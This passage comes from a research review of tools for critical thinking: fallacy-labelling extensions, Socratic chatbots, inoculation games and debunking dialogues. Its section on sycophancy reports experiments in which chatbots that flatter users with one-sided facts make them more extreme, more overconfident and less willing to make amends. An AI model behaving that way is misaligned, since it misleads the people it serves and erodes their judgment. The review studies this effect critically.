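*The Fairest Test*, an essay by one of the researchers, describes an exception. Mildly worded counterarguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a similar result. In that experiment, information persuaded partisans whether or not it suited their side, unless the researchers had first made them feel adversarial. Those partisans dismissed unwelcome information and disagreed more after considering the same facts.

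Hostility may also help explain the earlier results. Taber and Lodge took their arguments from campaign groups and party platforms to provoke strong feelings. If people defend themselves because they feel provoked, the first premise of the ammunition argument is true only some of the time. The shopkeeper's opening remark that the council had lost its mind also matters more than the map suggests, because a councillor who reads it may not consider the rest of the letter.

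### Giving people facts for both sides

Taber and Lodge found that students who knew more polarised more, but they did not vary how much anyone knew. In a 2025 experiment, *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, researchers randomly chose which of 1,011 Americans would study a large set of facts about gun control, some favourable to each side, with a small payment for learning them. People learned the unwelcome facts as well as the welcome ones, and their attitudes became more moderate. The effect was still visible a month later.

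This is the most direct evidence against the idea that knowledge only helps people defend their side, because people were randomly assigned to receive the knowledge. The earlier correlation was misleading, probably because people who care about guns collect facts about them, mostly from sources that share their views. The experiment presented both sides and paid people to remember them, which rarely happens in ordinary life, so it would be rash to conclude that more news makes people more moderate.

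The participants also learned facts, not how to find flaws. Learning that most of Mill Street's customers drive gives a resident something new to take into account, whereas learning to spot a false choice gives her a skill she can apply to whichever arguments she chooses. To test the ammunition argument properly, researchers would have to teach that skill to a random half of a group, then see how everyone judged sound and unsound arguments from both sides of an issue they cared about. McKenna and Dunning's training is a step in this direction, but it taught statistics and covered only one issue.

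An argument's effect also depends on which belief it addresses. *When Information Affects Attitudes* used language models to ask people about a strongly held attitude and the belief most central to it. Some participants then received a factual argument against that belief, while others received one against a belief relevant to the issue that they had not mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still present a week later. Arguments against the central belief changed the overall attitude more, and for longer.

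This could account for some of the stubbornness that looks like motivated reasoning. The resident supports the car ban mainly because of her children's lungs. If the shopkeeper refutes her point about trade and she doesn't change her mind, he may call her closed-minded, but her support depended little on that point. By contrast, Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI-written messages moderated some people's attitudes, and that messages tailored to the recipient worked little better than a single generic one. The two results may be compatible, since a message can suit a person's age, party or interests and still miss the reason she holds her view.

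### Ammunition from a machine

Until recently, people had to come up with their own counterarguments, and Taber and Lodge expected those who knew little to be less biased partly because they lacked the means to do so. Chatbots have removed this limit. The shopkeeper can paste in the council's report and get a list of its ten weakest points within minutes. If he never does the same with his own letter, he has the one-sided skill that the ammunition argument describes, without having taken any lessons.

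Chatbots often agree with their users more than the facts justify, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence" (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots, some set up to agree with the user and some to disagree. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots changed people's views mainly by supplying one-sided facts, while their validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

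The same thing happens with private quarrels. In "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again.

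These experiments fit the ammunition argument better than anything in the numeracy research, but skill has almost no part in them. The supply of arguments changed people's views, and a disagreeable chatbot could move them the other way. But Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. A shopkeeper who can choose his chatbot can choose which side he hears from, like the students with the sixteen hidden arguments, who opened six from their own side despite being told to be fair.

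## Tools that label propaganda and fallacies in a text

Instead of asking a chatbot for counterarguments, the shopkeeper can install a browser extension that marks doubtful passages in whatever he reads and names the fault in each. Developers hope these tools will make people read more critically, and some also hope readers will learn to spot the same tricks on their own. People report reading more carefully while the labels are on the screen, but in the best test so far, they showed no sign of having learned anything once the labels were gone.

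### How a labelling tool works

Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested a typical tool, a browser extension. The reader selects text on a web page, and the extension sends it to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, along with definitions and examples of 14 propaganda techniques. GPT-4o is instructed to find every use of a technique, copy the exact passage and explain why it counts as propaganda. The extension then highlights each copied passage on the page and attaches the explanation. A second function searches Google for background on a claim, skips websites with a poor reputation for accuracy, and writes a short summary with links.

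Given the resident's speech about the car ban, the tool would probably mark "choking our children" as loaded language. It would mark her choice between banning cars and giving up on the centre as a black-and-white fallacy, the list's name for a false choice. But it could easily miss her unstated assumption that the traffic would disappear, because there is no passage to highlight.

Some techniques on the list aren't always faults. The list defines an appeal to authority as treating a claim as true because a valid expert supports it, and gives the example of a statement by the World Health Organisation about a medicine. Levy would say that a sensible person relies on such statements all the time. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes another labelling tool with a stricter definition, which requires that the supposed authority not really be one on the subject. One tool could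 therefore flag a sentence that the other would not.

### One article with the tool, the next without

Hoferer and colleagues randomly assigned 506 native English speakers, none with a background in media or political studies, to five groups.

| People | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Did not read it | No help |
| 103 | Did not read it | Read an overview of the 14 techniques beforehand |
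| 102 | Tool with labels and explanations | No help |
| 101 | Tool with labels and background information | No help |
| 100 | Tool with labels, explanations and background information | No help |

A week later, 424 of them read a third article without any help.

After each article, participants answered six questions about how they had read it. One scale ran from a quick skim to a slow, careful read, and another from easy, automatic thinking to significant mental effort. Hoferer and colleagues call the result a critical-thinking score, but it measures how hard people felt they were thinking, not how well they thought.

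All three groups that used the tool scored higher on the first article than the control group, which never had the tool, did on the second. On the second article, the tool users' scores fell and no longer differed reliably from the control group's. A week later, only one of the ten comparisons between the groups was statistically significant, which could easily be chance.

The benefit during use is uncertain because it comes from comparing different articles. Nobody read the first article without the tool, so that article itself may have made people read more slowly. An earlier experiment by Zavolokina and colleagues (2024) also found a benefit, which makes that explanation less likely. But people given highlights to inspect and explanations to read will naturally report reading more slowly, and Hoferer and colleagues acknowledge that their groups did different amounts of work.

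The lack of a lasting benefit is better established, because everyone read the same second article and the tool users read it without help. A small benefit is still possible, since an experiment with about 100 people in each group would probably have missed an effect much below *d* = 0.4.

Participants also judged whether passages contained propaganda. Those who had used the tool said it had made them more aware of propaganda techniques, but they were no better at identifying them than those who had not. The correct answers came from the tool's own labels, so a reader who had a good reason to reject one of GPT-4o's labels would have been marked wrong. Still, if people had learned the tool's standards by using it, their answers should have matched its labels more often than the other participants' answers did.

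Hoferer and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the tool instead of developing the skill themselves. Unlike the Princeton mapping students, the participants read one article that a machine had already marked up, so they had little practice and no feedback on their own judgments. People might learn more if they used such a tool for months, but this experiment did not test that.

### Skeptik and Iffy-Or-Not

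Iffy-Or-Not looks for five fallacies in online discussions, such as attacking a person instead of their argument, and highlights the passages where it finds them. It suggests web searches and questions to consider beside each highlight, but doesn't label the claim true or false. Lim and colleagues asked 18 people to read one Reddit post with the tool and another without it. The participants picked two dubious passages in each post and wrote notes to inform later readers.

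With the tool, people started an average of 4.1 searches, compared with 2.9 without it, and looked at more of the results. They were equally satisfied with their notes in both conditions, and Lim and colleagues observed that they wrote them in much the same style. The researchers did not score the notes for accuracy or test whether people had become better at picking out bad arguments.

The tool showed users an accuracy figure of 84% for its labels. Lim and colleagues had calculated this mostly from short examples on student quiz websites, each written to illustrate one fallacy. The only sentences without a fallacy in the test were statements of scientific fact. The figure therefore measures how well the model names textbook fallacies, not how often it flags a reasonable argument on Reddit. Lim and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and today's best models would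 probably do better.

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a fallacy-labeling tool unreliable, because most sentences don't contain a fallacy. In a 40-sentence article with four fallacious sentences, a tool that catches all four and wrongly flags a tenth of the others will highlight about eight sentences, nearly half of them wrongly.

*Skeptik* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar extension for news articles. The extension looks for nine fallacies and labels passages that "may be" examples. A reader who clicks on a label can get a brief correction, a longer one with evidence, or a warning about similar claims she might meet later. She can also ask the model about the label.

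In a study by Fan and colleagues, fifty people tried Skeptik on sample articles and gave its detection, labels and corrections average ratings between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5. Five experts were also mostly positive. But the study had no comparison group, and it did not test whether readers could find fallacies themselves or changed their minds about anything they read.

Fan and colleagues also ran the detector on 3,825 articles that trained analysts had rated for reliability. Less reliable articles had more flags per thousand words, with a correlation of −0.30. This suggests the flags detect something real, though they admit that the correlation doesn't prove the flagged passages contain fallacies.

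One of Skeptik's own examples is unconvincing. An article in the *Economist* says that few people attend the Iowa caucuses, local meetings at which party members vote for candidates. It adds that extreme cold can reduce turnout further and that a blizzard is on the way. Skeptik labels this a hasty generalisation, but a blizzard is a good reason to expect fewer people to attend.

Lim and colleagues came closest to testing belief change in a preliminary study they ran before building their tool. Twelve students chose the discussion they felt most strongly about and read seven comments on it. They then studied five slides on how to judge arguments and recognise persuasion, and reread the comments. Many said they had become more critical and more neutral. Only three changed their position, each by one point on a seven-point scale, and none changed sides. Some also found this way of reading tiring,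 which is one reason Lim and colleagues wanted to automate part of it.

### Loaded words can hide bad logic

Loaded language may make the structure of an argument harder to see. For *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional language to 200 fallacious arguments while trying to keep the reasoning the same. Some rewrites added a personal story or a vivid image. Others only swapped in stronger words, such as changing "don't like" to "hate" in a claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist.

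Three people judged each of the 200 originals and 800 rewrites. They recognised about 91% of the originals as fallacious, compared with 86% of the rewrites. They were also worse at naming the type of fallacy in the rewrites. Their F1 score, which combines the share of each type's examples they found with how often their labels were right, fell 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. Loaded words reduced performance the most with three of the four models, even though they added the least text. Chen and colleagues suggest that an added story leaves the original fallacy intact, whereas loaded words are mixed into the argument itself.

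The emotional rewrites were barely more convincing than the originals, and most of the arguments were so weak that people gave them the lowest possible rating. Because the study included no sound arguments, it can't show whether people became worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less willing to call anything a fallacy.

If the effect is real, labeling the loaded words could help a reader notice the bad logic underneath, or it could distract her from it. The resident's phrase about choking children is the most obvious target in her speech, and a listener who dismisses it may feel that he has answered her argument.

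### Warning people in advance

Hoferer et al. and Fan et al. both based their tools on inoculation, which means warning people about a persuasive technique, usually with a weak example, before someone tries to persuade them with it. Labels fit this idea only loosely, because they appear while someone is already reading the propaganda.

Inoculation in the usual sense has a better record. In "Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media" (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos about manipulation techniques, several of which were also fallacies. Lim and colleagues report that people who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques and more confident in their ability to do so.

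The best-known inoculation programme is the game Bad News, in which players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, such as impersonating someone with a fake account and using emotional language. More than a million people have played it, and in early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using signal detection theory. They concluded that the games had generally made players more suspicious of all news, but no better at telling true news from false. They point out that this could do harm, because a person who stops believing that COVID-19 vaccines work is in more danger than one who believes that phone masts spread the disease.

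The older studies could easily have missed any drop in belief in true items because they used so few of them. One asked people to rate 18 false tweets and only three true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated that study with 353 Canadian students and eight true tweets. Half the students played Bad News and half played Tetris. Bad News lowered belief in false tweets (*d* = 0.58), as in the original study, but it lowered belief in true ones almost as much (*d* = 0.51).

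The reanalysis found two experiments in which players of Bad News became more discerning, but both have flaws. In one, the true headlines were so familiar that nearly everyone already believed them, so only ratings of the false ones had much room to fall. In the other, with 1,002 people in India, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a new test with 150 Indian participants, in which half saw the sets in reverse order and the participants' discernment did not improve.

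Defenders of inoculation have since pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people in a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). They found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. One of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create Bad News, but the team used the kind of analysis its critics had called for.

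The two sides may be closer on discernment than they appear. *Re-examining the bad news game* lists the results of earlier experiments, and most show a gain in discernment of less than 0.2. Many of these gains are too small to distinguish from zero in a single experiment, but a pooled analysis could detect them. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. People may become warier just from rating similar items twice, and Graham and colleagues' Tetris players became slightly warier, but their Bad News players became much more so. The games probably improve discernment a little, but it is unclear whether they also make people find true news less credible.

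Practice with feedback seems to help. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* reports that people became more discerning when the researchers added feedback exercises to Bad News and another game, Harmony Square. Most of the improvement came from recognising real news, not from becoming more suspicious of all news. Morewedge and colleagues' detective game also gave players feedback on their own mistakes.

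### A bad argument for a true conclusion

A reader who correctly spots every fallacy in a text can still make the mistake of rejecting a conclusion because someone argued badly for it. Philosophers call this the fallacy fallacy. A fallacious argument fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, if someone argues that smoking is dangerous because they read it in a horoscope, the argument is worthless, but smoking is still dangerous.

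The resident's false choice gives no reason to ban cars, but her argument about health doesn't depend on that false choice. To show that the ban is a bad idea, the shopkeeper would need evidence, such as a count of customers who drive.

A fallacy can still be weak evidence against a conclusion if people who are wrong argue badly more often. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the ban is a good policy. She also thinks that 40% of speeches for good policies contain a fallacy, compared with 60% of speeches for bad ones. After hearing a fallacy, she should put the chance that the ban is a good policy at

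0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 40%.

Her confidence drops by ten percentage points, far less than it would take for her to decide that the ban is wrong. If fallacies were equally common on both sides, her confidence shouldn't drop at all.

In the tool's description, Lim and colleagues warned users about the fallacy fallacy, yet three of the 18 said they had committed it. One said it is "easy to dismiss something as false if it contains a fallacy". The true number could be higher, since people don't always notice what has influenced them. Another user worried that readers would make the opposite mistake and assume that anything without a highlight was accurate.

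The danger is greater when people choose what to check. Hoferer and colleagues' tool analyses only the text its user selects, so the shopkeeper could use it as one-sidedly as a chatbot. If he also thinks a fallacy in an argument disproves its conclusion, he will feel even surer that the ban is wrong. None of these studies tested whether partisans use the tools this way.

### Labels that change what writers do

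Labels could also improve public debate without teaching readers anything, if writers expected to be caught misleading them. In 2025 Forethought, a research foundation, proposed "rhetoric highlighting", which would automatically mark misleading rhetoric as people read. Longterm Wiki's *Design Sketches for Collective Epistemics*, a summary of the proposal, describes it as one of five tools meant to encourage honesty by helping readers reliably notice lies and evasions and penalise the people responsible.

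Hoferer and colleagues' results are less of a problem for this plan, because readers wouldn't need to remember anything a week later if the labels were always there. Forethought estimated that highlighting would cost between one dollar and several hundred dollars per hour of reading, because it would take many language model queries. Models have become much cheaper since, so accuracy is now likely to be the bigger obstacle.

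Longterm Wiki suggests combining the highlighter with another of the five tools, which would trace claims to their sources. The reader could then see when a sentence misreports a study's result. This would be more useful than a label for loaded language, because she would learn that a piece of evidence is missing. If the shopkeeper wrote that the traders' association had counted 80% of customers arriving by car, and his readers could see that it had counted 50%, they would have a reason to reconsider the closures.

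The wiki also suggests adding up the flags on everything an author writes and lowering the author's reliability score accordingly, even if the factual claims are accurate. This would partly build the fallacy fallacy into the system. The correlation that Fan and colleagues found suggests that flags are only weak evidence of how far to trust a source. The resident would lose points for saying that cars are choking children, even if she were right about the air. A writer who made up a pollution figure and reported it in neutral language would lose none, unless another tool checked the number.

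## Chatbots that only ask questions about a belief

A chatbot can ask people to state and examine their reasons for a belief without offering facts or a counterargument. This is called Socratic questioning. It leaves people to find the faults in their own beliefs, whereas a labelling tool points out faults that a machine has found. It appeals to designers partly because a chatbot that states no facts can't get them wrong. People tend to soften their views after such conversations, but in the first large study, participants who wrote a few sentences alone softened theirs about as much, and some participants might have softened theirs even if they had done nothing.

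### A street epistemologist called Chip

Street epistemology is a way of talking to believers that the philosopher Peter Boghossian promoted in his 2014 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*. The questioner asks how the other person came to hold the belief and whether that is a reliable way of finding things out, rather than debating whether the belief is true. According to *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, the evidence for the method had been only anecdotal, because long conversations with a large sample of believers cost too much before language models made them cheap.

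*Instructions to “street epistemologist” chatbot* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the script for Chip, a chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. Chip had to be friendly and humble, ask one question at a time, and never praise or evaluate an answer. It began by checking what the person meant by the belief. Then it asked whether the belief mattered to her, how she had come to hold it, what reservations she had, and how she would view evidence against it. Next, it gently challenged her assumptions, asked whether the belief had affected any big choices in her life, and summarised the conversation. A chat typically took five minutes.

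If Chip questioned the resident about the car ban, she might say that her friends had convinced her, that she worries about people who can't walk far, and that she would reconsider if the air got worse. But the weak point in her argument is where the drivers would go, and Chip's script includes no particular reason to ask about that. Most of its questions are about where a belief came from and how firmly the person holds it, whereas an argument map shows what a conclusion depends on.

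The sample conversations contain little close reasoning. One participant believed that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had been murdered to protect his associates. When Chip asked where the belief came from, the participant mentioned years of "chatter", and later agreed that undeniable proof to the contrary would settle the matter. Chip also asked whether there were any unsupported assumptions, and moved on when the participant answered "No". Another participant believed that the Food and Drug Administration was hiding natural cures and, when asked for evidence, described how unsafe New York had become.

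Chip was also less neutral than it sounded. Participants were told in advance that it would only ask questions, not state facts or opinions. But Chip was instructed to "gently guide" people to see contradictions in their beliefs, and to highlight in its closing summary areas where they had shown willingness to reconsider. Participants rated the belief again just after reading that summary. Someone who has just approved a description of herself as open to changing her mind may lower her rating to match.

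### Four groups and four similar drops

The April 2024 survey included 2,036 Americans. Most of those who qualified reflected on one of seven conspiracy theories, including a plot to kill President Kennedy and the claim that school shootings were staged. The rest reflected on a statement about food, for example that spicy food is good for the metabolism. The table shows what each group did and roughly how far its average rating fell on a scale from 0 to 10.

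| Belief | Task | Approximate drop | Approximate effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theory | Chat with Chip | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Conspiracy theory | List the reasons for endorsing it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Conspiracy theory | List the reservations that prevent full endorsement | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Food | List the reservations that prevent full endorsement | 0.4 | 0.2 |

These figures are estimates that combine the coefficients in *Regression results from Figure 1* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) with the average age, sex, education and race of the people surveyed. Each effect size is the drop divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, which was about 2 points.

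All four drops were statistically significant, but no two differed significantly from each other, and the chatbot did not outperform a blank text box. Listing reservations about a conspiracy theory may work slightly better than the other tasks. If so, the reason could be that asking people "precisely which reservations" they had presupposes that they had some.

The drop among people who listed their reasons is the most surprising, since Crawford and Ruscio's participants held their positions more strongly after justifying them. The drop may have occurred because people had little practice defending a conspiracy theory, or it may have had little to do with the task.

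### Drops that could have happened anyway

The researchers picked beliefs with high ratings and had no group that skipped the reflection, so some of each drop may be regression to the mean.

Suppose the average rating of a theory among everyone surveyed is 5, and the correlation between two ratings a few minutes apart is 0.9. People who gave the theory an 8 the first time will then give it an average of

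5 + 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 7.7

the second time, even if they spend the interval looking out of the window. That drop of 0.3 would account for most of the change in three of the four groups. The real figure could be higher or lower, since the average and the correlation are both invented. But regression to the mean would produce similar drops in groups that did quite different things, and the study found similar drops.

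People may also answer more cautiously the second time for other reasons. In the experiments on helicopters and zippers, participants had not been selected for high ratings, yet ratings fell even among those who had only copied out a text. The drop was equivalent to about 0.3 points on Chip's longer scale.

Before the tasks, participants said how far they agreed with four general statements, such as that secret plots control much of our lives. The third who agreed most showed no significant change in their belief ratings in any condition. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* suggests that a belief is harder to shift when it expresses a person's whole view of the world.

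This is plausible, but regression to the mean predicts much the same pattern. Someone who sees plots everywhere probably gives most conspiracy theories about an 8, so we wouldn't expect her rating to fall. If she rarely believes such theories, an 8 is more likely to be unusually high for her. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for why the conspiracy-minded also changed less on food, unless the four statements partly measured a habit of agreeing with survey statements in general.

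People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate didn't change significantly either, though one might expect them to be the most willing to revise it. The researchers suspect these participants were really reporting how sure they were of being right.

Whatever the cause, questioning seems to have the least effect on highly conspiracy-minded people. The researchers point out that these people are the most likely to support or commit violence. Many people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey hardly think about it otherwise, so lowering their belief rating by half a point may prevent very little harm.

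### Socratic dialogue with a proper comparison

*Beyond argumentation*, a 2025 working paper by the Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez, deals with the main weakness of the Chip study. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, an online platform for public debate. Enríquez randomly assigned people to have a Socratic dialogue or do something else, so regression to the mean should affect the groups equally.

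The first experiment concerned gun purchases by people with mental illnesses. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) appears to be a registration of the same study and describes the tasks. In the Socratic dialogue, a language model asked open-ended questions about a participant's argument and gave no opinions. A second group wrote a paragraph supporting their view without help. A third talked to a model about their feelings on the issue and how to manage them, and a fourth had a model correct their grammar. The plan also included a group who just waited two minutes, about as long as the dialogue was expected to take.

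Participants with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after writing out their case in a paragraph, having a conversation about feelings or getting grammar corrections. This suggests that neither talking to a machine nor writing out one's case was enough to produce the full effect.

The second experiment, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification rules, compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate. They were also less likely to endorse extreme comments, and donations across party lines increased. The donations are more convincing than the ratings, because a person who wants to seem reasonable can change a rating for free.

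The effect was largest on abortion, the issue on which Republicans and Democrats had agreed most beforehand. Here too, the people who changed their views were mostly those who held them weakly: they had low confidence at the start, readily followed cues from political leaders, and had little contact with the other party. A month later, only part of the effect remained, and there was little sign of change on issues the dialogue had not covered.

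Some of the advantage could come from participants in the comparison groups becoming more extreme in their views. Tesser's review found that thinking about an opinion can have this effect, and a person who writes a paragraph in favour of her view or polishes its grammar is thinking about it. The people who only waited would be the best check on this.

### Other perspectives, not better arguments

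The Socratic dialogue prompted people to give arguments for their position, which seems similar to the lists of reasons that had failed to moderate anyone in the policy experiments. The dialogue may differ because a chatbot can keep asking questions after the point where a person would be satisfied with their list. The resident might write that traffic causes most of the dirty air and stop there. If a chatbot asks how she knows the traffic would disappear, she has to think about what the drivers would do.

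If this explanation is right, people should moderate their views as they discover the gaps in their arguments, and their arguments should improve. The researchers seem to have hoped for this. Braley's main outcomes include the thoughtfulness of each participant's argument, scored from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth, and the plan offered some participants a bonus for the best arguments. But when Enríquez analysed the text of the conversations, moderation was associated with considering other perspectives, not with better arguments.

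The resident might therefore soften her view because a question led her to picture a delivery driver or the shopkeeper, even though her argument for the ban still had the same gap. Haidt would expect this, since he thinks imagining another person's situation can change a judgment when analysis does not. If he and Enríquez are right, a Socratic chatbot may change a user's mind without her seeing the structure of her belief.

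The text analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because nobody randomly assigned people to consider other perspectives. Participants whose views are already softening will probably mention the other side more. In the self-persuasion experiments described earlier, people who first took an opponent's perspective became less receptive to the other side, so not every form of perspective-taking helps. Perhaps it helps when people arrive at another perspective while examining their own reasons, but not when a researcher tells them to adopt one.

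More moderate views aren't necessarily better ones, either. Nobody can mark a position on abortion as correct, and the experiments didn't test whether people got better at judging facts about guns. The experiments are good evidence that questions can make some people more willing to compromise, at least for a while.

### A lesson in humility

A chatbot can try to make people more willing to doubt their beliefs in general, without questioning any particular one. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 Americans to one of two kinds of conversation with GPT-4.1. In the treatment, participants spent four minutes explaining intellectual humility in their own words, then four applying it to a scenario, and a final four inventing situations where it helps or where its absence causes problems. At each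 turn the model made a short comment and asked one open question. The comparison group had conversations of similar length about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Participants rated themselves on six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", using a seven-point scale. The average rose by 0.26 points after the lesson in humility and by 0.07 after the other conversations. The difference of 0.19 was the same two weeks later. Of the participants who had the lesson, 14.5% improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 4.5% of those who had the other conversations.

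Mahjabin and Baten report an immediate effect of 0.46 standard deviations. They divided by the standard deviation of people's gains, which was small because most participants hardly changed. Dividing by the standard deviation of scores before the conversation gives an effect of about 0.25.

The meaning of the scores is less certain. The chatbot was instructed to promote intellectual humility, and participants spent twelve minutes explaining why it is valuable before rating their own. Many people would rate themselves slightly higher after that, just as players of the detective game knew what to say about their own biases. Because the effect lasted, a passing wish to please is a less likely explanation, but people could also remember for two weeks which answers sound humble. Mahjabin and Baten argue that the questionnaire predicts behaviour such as seeking out information, and that nobody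 yet has a good behavioural test of general humility.

They also acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the Socratic questions from that of the staged lesson around them. Because they did not ask about any specific belief, a participant could have left the study agreeing that her opinions might be wrong without doubting any particular one.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Other designers have people argue with a chatbot that takes a side. This goes beyond Socratic questioning, but it shows what difference taking a side makes. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 469 American partisans to conversations with GPT-5.1 and another 58 to write an essay alone. The chatbot played an outspoken acquaintance at a party, and the participant always had to oppose it. Some participants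 therefore defended their own view on a topic such as postal voting or oil drilling, while others had to argue against their own view because the chatbot had taken their side.

People who defended their own view moved further towards the other side than people who argued against it (*d* = 0.20), and their feelings about people who disagreed with them improved more (*d* = 0.21). Classroom debates and research on considering the opposite had suggested that arguing against oneself would open more minds. Among those who defended their own view, people who faced the chatbot shifted more than people who wrote an essay (*d* = 0.43), though the essay group was very small.

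The likely reason is that people who defended their own view heard the chatbot's counterarguments, while those who argued against themselves heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. Straight afterwards, the second group reported less understanding of the other side's perspective than people who had written the same kind of essay alone (*d* = 0.53). If a chatbot asks the resident to play the shopkeeper and then replies with excellent points about air pollution, it gives her more arguments for her own view.

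Some participants debated a chatbot that argued to win, while others debated one that looked for common ground and said things like "Help me see what I'm missing". People who had to argue against their own view warmed more to their opponents with the second kind of chatbot (*d* = 0.26). The tone made little difference among people defending their own view.

The benefits of defending one's own view seem to have been short-lived. The improvement in feelings had disappeared two weeks later, when participants began a second session on a new topic. Their opinions on issues the chatbot had not discussed never changed. People who had argued against their own view scored slightly higher on a general measure of perspective-taking after the two weeks, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that they kept thinking about the arguments they had come up with. That analysis was unplanned, and 17% of the people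 told to argue against their own view failed to do so, which makes it hard to know how the exercise affects people who do it.

### Questions that weaken true beliefs

Chip's script would work just as well on someone who believes that vaccines are safe. After explaining how she came to believe it and listing a few reservations, she might rate the belief a little lower. In the survey, ratings of statements about food fell about as much as ratings of conspiracy theories, and the researchers conclude that the effect of reflection isn't limited to false statements. They warn that someone with bad intentions could use a questioning chatbot to undermine true beliefs, at least in the short term.

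The method changes belief without improving discernment. Suppose a thousand people hold a false belief and a thousand hold a true one, all rating their belief 8 out of 10, and questioning lowers everyone's rating to 7.6. Nobody has become better at telling the true claim from the false one. If a platform questions only the people who hold the false belief, the public's beliefs become slightly more accurate, but only because someone at the platform already knew which claim was false.

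Another problem with Chip's question about where a belief came from is that the user has to judge the source herself, because Chip must not evaluate answers. The believer in vaccines will probably answer that her doctor recommended them, and the believer in the Epstein theory mentioned chatter. Both relied on what other people say, but a doctor is a good source on vaccines and chatter is a poor one on murder. If the vaccine believer doesn't notice this difference, she may lose confidence in a belief that rests on good authority, so Levy's objection to the policy explanations applies here too.

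Defenders reply that questions leave the judgment to the user. The philosopher Lara (2021) argues that strengthening a person's morality requires taking her autonomy seriously, and proposes a virtual assistant that uses Socratic dialogue to prepare its user to deliberate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue similarly that in politics AI systems should inform people's choices without pressing them toward particular conclusions. They favour Socratic prompts because these bring in no outside arguments. In Enríquez's experiments, participants felt as much in control after the Socratic dialogue as those in the other groups.

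The reply has some force. A user can ignore a question more easily than a confident statement, and if she changes her mind, she does so for reasons she can state. But her feeling of control is weak evidence that she has it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers didn't know that the position of a stocking had affected their choice, and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbots that flattered their opinions were unbiased.

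A chatbot can also put pressure on people through questions that contain no claims. Chip let believers explain how they had come to their view, but its script then turned to their reservations, evidence against the belief and challenges to their assumptions. A chatbot that looked for unsupported assumptions only in the case for the car ban could turn a town against it, even if every question were fair. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in July 2025 Washington, D.C. became the first American city to adopt deliberation.io, whose tools include Socratic dialogue. When a city government runs such a platform, residents have good reason to ask who chooses the topics and whether supporters and opponents of a policy get equally searching questions.

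A small loss of confidence might be acceptable if it led people to check their beliefs. The participant who believed in hidden cures said that evidence against the belief would be a reason to "look in to it more". Someone who did that with a true belief should find support for it and regain confidence, and those whose belief was false might discover the mistake. None of these studies recorded whether participants looked anything up.

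## Chatbots that answer a believer's reasons with evidence

Someone who plans to look into a belief after talking to a questioning chatbot may never do so. Another kind of chatbot asks what a person believes and why, then answers those reasons then and there with facts and arguments. This approach has weakened belief in conspiracy theories far more than most earlier methods. But chatbots can promote conspiracy theories about as well as they can debunk them. People who get an AI's help with one false claim also don't seem to become better at spotting others.

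### A reply to the reasons a person gave

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and describe the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given the person's reasons and told to argue the person out of the belief. A comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

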